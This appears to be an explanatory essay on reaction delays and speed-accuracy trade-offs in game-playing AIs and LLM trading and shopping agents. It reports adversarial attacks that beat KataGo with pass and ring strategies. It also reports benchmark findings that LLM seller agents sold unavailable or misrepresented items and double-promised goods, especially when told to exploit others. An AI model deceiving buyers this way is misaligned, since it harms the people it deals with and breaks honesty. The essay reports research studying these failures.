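In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five learned to control a whole team, mostly by playing against itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain its reaction delay in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The game runs at 30 frames per second, but the agent acted only on every fourth frame, and the game ran for four more frames while it computed each action. It therefore took 5 to 8 frames to respond to an unexpected event, or 217 milliseconds on average. People take about 250 milliseconds in controlled tests, and probably longer during a game.

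The agent waited 133 milliseconds between actions and also had a reaction delay. OpenAI wanted these limits to bring the agent closer to human speed and to save computing power, since neither the game nor the neural network had to stop for the other. The network received its own previous action as an input, which helps an agent keep track of actions that have not yet taken effect.

An earlier version had reacted within 80 milliseconds. OpenAI raised this to 200 in the summer of 2018 and saw no sign that the agent played differently. It attributed the agent's strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. OpenAI reported that the agent won two out of three games that August against a team of mostly current or former professionals. The agent lost to two professional teams later that month, but in April 2019 it won both games against the world champions, OG. It was still training throughout, so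 these results don't isolate the effect of the delay, but they show that a program can play at the highest level with a delay of this length.

A game lasts about 45 minutes, and many plans take several minutes to work, so a delay of 217 milliseconds matters little to most of them. The same delay would reduce the lag-following agent's average gain by about 12% if the lag were one second, and eliminate it if the lag were 200 milliseconds.

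Berner and colleagues also tested whether creative opponents could find a consistent weakness in OpenAI Five by letting the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99% if we exclude the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, and one team was responsible for ten of those losses, according to GamesBeat. That team may have found a strategy the agent could not counter, or it may just have been very good and played a lot.

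### Action limits in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds an economy and can control hundreds of units. DeepMind's AlphaStar first beat professional players in December 2018. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reports that many observers complained it had won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa considers this mostly right, though hard to measure. For the next version, DeepMind (2019) set stricter limits with the help of a professional player, Dario Wünsch.

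*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the limits on AlphaStar's speed. In matches against people, though not in training, AlphaStar needed about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action. It also decided in advance when to look at the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, so it could be slow to notice something unexpected. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the game's designers assumed players with human limits, and that removing those limits would change the game.

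The cap of 22 actions averages one every 227 milliseconds but sets no minimum delay between actions. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so AlphaStar could in principle use up its allowance in about one second and then do nothing for four. A trader with the same allowance could trade in quick bursts whenever a leader moved.

AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league with each of StarCraft II's three races and ranked above 99.8% of human players. In smaller training experiments, tighter action limits made the agent much weaker. Looser limits also weakened it, which surprised Vinyals and colleagues. They suggest that an agent with more actions may spend its training on the fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies. A limit on speed can therefore affect what an agent learns as well as how well it carries that out.

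These matches were a poor test of whether an opponent could exploit AlphaStar, because it played from anonymous accounts and people could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. To find weaknesses during training, they added "exploiter" agents that learned to beat the current versions of the main agents.

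### An opponent trained to beat one program

The board game Go provides better evidence on exploitation. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict how it would play, but had no access to the network's internal values.

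The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It set up positions in which KataGo passed while behind on points, then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo didn't search ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

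A second adversary, trained against the corrected program with about 14% of KataGo's computing power, induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. An agent can evidently beat the best human players and still lose to a simple strategy aimed at its particular mistakes. The victories of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are therefore weak evidence about how easily a determined opponent could exploit them.

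### More time to think

Before each move, KataGo normally searches through possible continuations and uses its neural network to judge the positions they lead to. Wang and colleagues varied the length of this search, measured in visits (roughly, positions examined). The results below are for KataGo without the rule against early passing.

| Visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
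|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Longer searches made KataGo harder to exploit, but it still lost most of its games with ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players. The fall in the attacker's win rate from 97.3% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 82% and 72% could be, because the last two rows cover only 50 games each.

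The board stays the same while KataGo searches, because its opponent has to wait, but a price can move while a trader thinks. Search time is therefore not a reaction delay, and we can't use the figures to work out how long a trader should wait.

Checking again before acting helps only if the second look can reveal the mistake. The Go program KataGo examines more positions when it has more time, but it uses the same network that evaluates rings of stones incorrectly. An agent that follows lagged correlations can detect a brief price push by looking again, but it would gain nothing from rereading the same price or repeating the same faulty forecast.

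### Defences against the Go attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing power as before. It won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. So a longer search protected the retrained KataGo much better than it had protected the original, which lost 82% of its games even with a million visits.

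In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had trained for longer, and tested two other defences. Using a slightly different ring, they beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attack, which used no ring, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against longer searches.

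The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, nine times. The final program usually beat the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, and the resulting program also lost to ring attacks.

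The newest version in these tests is from May 2024, so KataGo may or may not still have the weakness. The tests also show that testing a defence, such as a trading delay, only against an existing attack can be misleading.

### Fast answers and good answers

Agents built on language models face a more direct conflict between speed and accuracy, because larger models and models that reason for longer tend to give better answers but take more time. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) introduces two tests of this trade-off, a simulation of high-frequency trading and the fighting game Street Fighter. In the game, models won more often as they became faster, until they lost so much accuracy that they began to win less often.

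The formula for the lag-following agent shows why the best compromise between speed and accuracy depends on the lag. Suppose a slow model takes 0.8 seconds and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the lagger's next move, while a fast model takes 0.1 seconds and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.4. With a lag of one second, the slow model earns an average of 0.21 cents per trade and the fast one earns 0.30 cents. With a lag of ten seconds, the slow model earns 1.45 cents and the fast one earns 1.00.

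*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a fast model handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower model. Some delays come from inefficient design. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes a trading agent that looks up similar past situations before it decides. Comparing market indicators instead of text cut each lookup from about 3.1 seconds to 0.006 seconds, and the agent's forecasts of price direction became 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

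Delay also matters in negotiations where an agreement loses value over time. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over supply contracts and reached a deal about 98–99% of the time. They took about three rounds, while ideally rational negotiators would have taken 1 to 1.5. The models achieved about 95% of the possible gains before accounting for the loss from delay, but only about 66% after.

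### Taking the first offer

In other settings, language models decide too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by researchers at Microsoft, in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them about prices and services, receives offers and pays for one. Its instructions are to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

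The agents chose the first offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first made a business 10 to 30 times as likely to win the order. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, as it chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%).

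When customers' AI agents decide very quickly, businesses have more reason to invest in fast replies than in good offers. Trading firms race each other in a similar way, but here the agents' quick decisions create the race. A business that knows the agents decide this way can profit from it without predicting anything about the customer.

It is less clear how much customers lose when agents habitually take the first offer. Taking the first of several identical offers does no harm, and the experiment's figures on the order of replies do not include how much money customers lost. Another result from the experiment suggests that the losses can be substantial. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents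 with more results contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer, but the extra information may also have confused the models.

### Waiting for all the offers

A shopping agent could remove the advantage of speed by setting a deadline and comparing all the offers that arrive before it. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for 14 dollars after one second, and another offers the same meal for 11 dollars after three seconds. An agent that takes the first offer pays 14 dollars, and the second restaurant gains nothing from its lower price. If the agent waits ten seconds, it pays 11 dollars, and the first restaurant would have to charge less than 11 dollars to win the order.

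Because the sellers are racing for one buyer, that buyer can end the race by waiting. This would work like a batch auction, except that no exchange has to impose it.

Bansal and colleagues did not test such a rule, and nobody else seems to have either. Their nearest comparison is the order of search results, which an agent sees all at once. When three identical businesses appeared in the results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the three about equally often. Sonnet 4.5 therefore had no strong preference for the first item on a list, although in some tests it always took the first offer when offers arrived one by one. This suggests that waiting would help, at least with a small number of offers.

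Collecting more offers would not help every model. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models a series of choices between hotels shown side by side, and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five models, all small and older, picked whichever hotel came first at least 88% of the time. A seller or platform that controls the order controls most of what such a model buys, however many offers the model has collected. Shuffling the offers would remove that control, but the model would then be choosing almost at random.

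The other 23 models did respond to what the hotels offered, but sellers could exploit some of their preferences too. Price hardly affected the choices of two of them, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B, until it reached about 200 dollars a night. A hotel that knew this could raise its price from 150 to 195 dollars with little risk of losing their bookings. Waiting to compare every offer would not protect the customer, because the agent would still accept the higher price.

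*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares free negotiation between agents with central procedures that match them by fixed rules. It concludes that markets of language-model agents need such procedures to avoid failing, but warns that some agents may not have understood the more complicated rules. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, because a central procedure also changes how agents are matched.

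### Agents that deal with cheats

Some agents do worse in a market because they face a better negotiator. Anthropic had versions of its model Claude trade volunteers' belongings without consulting the volunteers during the negotiations. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people represented by weaker models got worse deals and did not notice. Customers who don't notice a loss have no reason to change agents, so the losses can continue.

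Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, studied outright cheating in a simulated second-hand market. They let 100 agents trade for 30 days, then ran the market for another week with the model under test controlling 20 of them. They ran that week under three conditions: ordinary instructions, sales targets and deadlines, and instructions to exploit other traders. Testing five models in three starting markets under each condition took 45 runs.

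Even with ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through when the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. With instructions to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The average agent's weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly because agents sold items they had never owned. These figures don't show whether any agent cheated the same buyer repeatedly.

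Time pressure made the sellers less reliable even when nobody told them to cheat. When they had targets and deadlines, the number of agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model tried more often to promise the same item to several buyers. The platform allowed this because it did not reserve an item after the seller accepted an offer. Like a stale price, the listing could keep attracting buyers after the item was no longer available.

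A minimum wait between purchases would only make the cheating less frequent. Holding the payment until the buyer has the item would work better, because a seller with nothing to deliver would never get paid. But the buyer's agent would have to check the item before confirming the deal. Agents in this market sometimes confirmed deals before the scheduled delivery or without inspecting the item, so the platform might have to enforce the rule.

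Evidence about a purchase sometimes arrives after any reasonable hold on the payment would have ended. In *MerchantBench* (2026), language models run simulated online shops. They see sales immediately but learn about product quality only later, from the outcomes of customers' orders. In representative runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced problems to the right product and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product on sale to observe it for longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. A supplier of poor goods could keep selling to a shop that ignores refunds.
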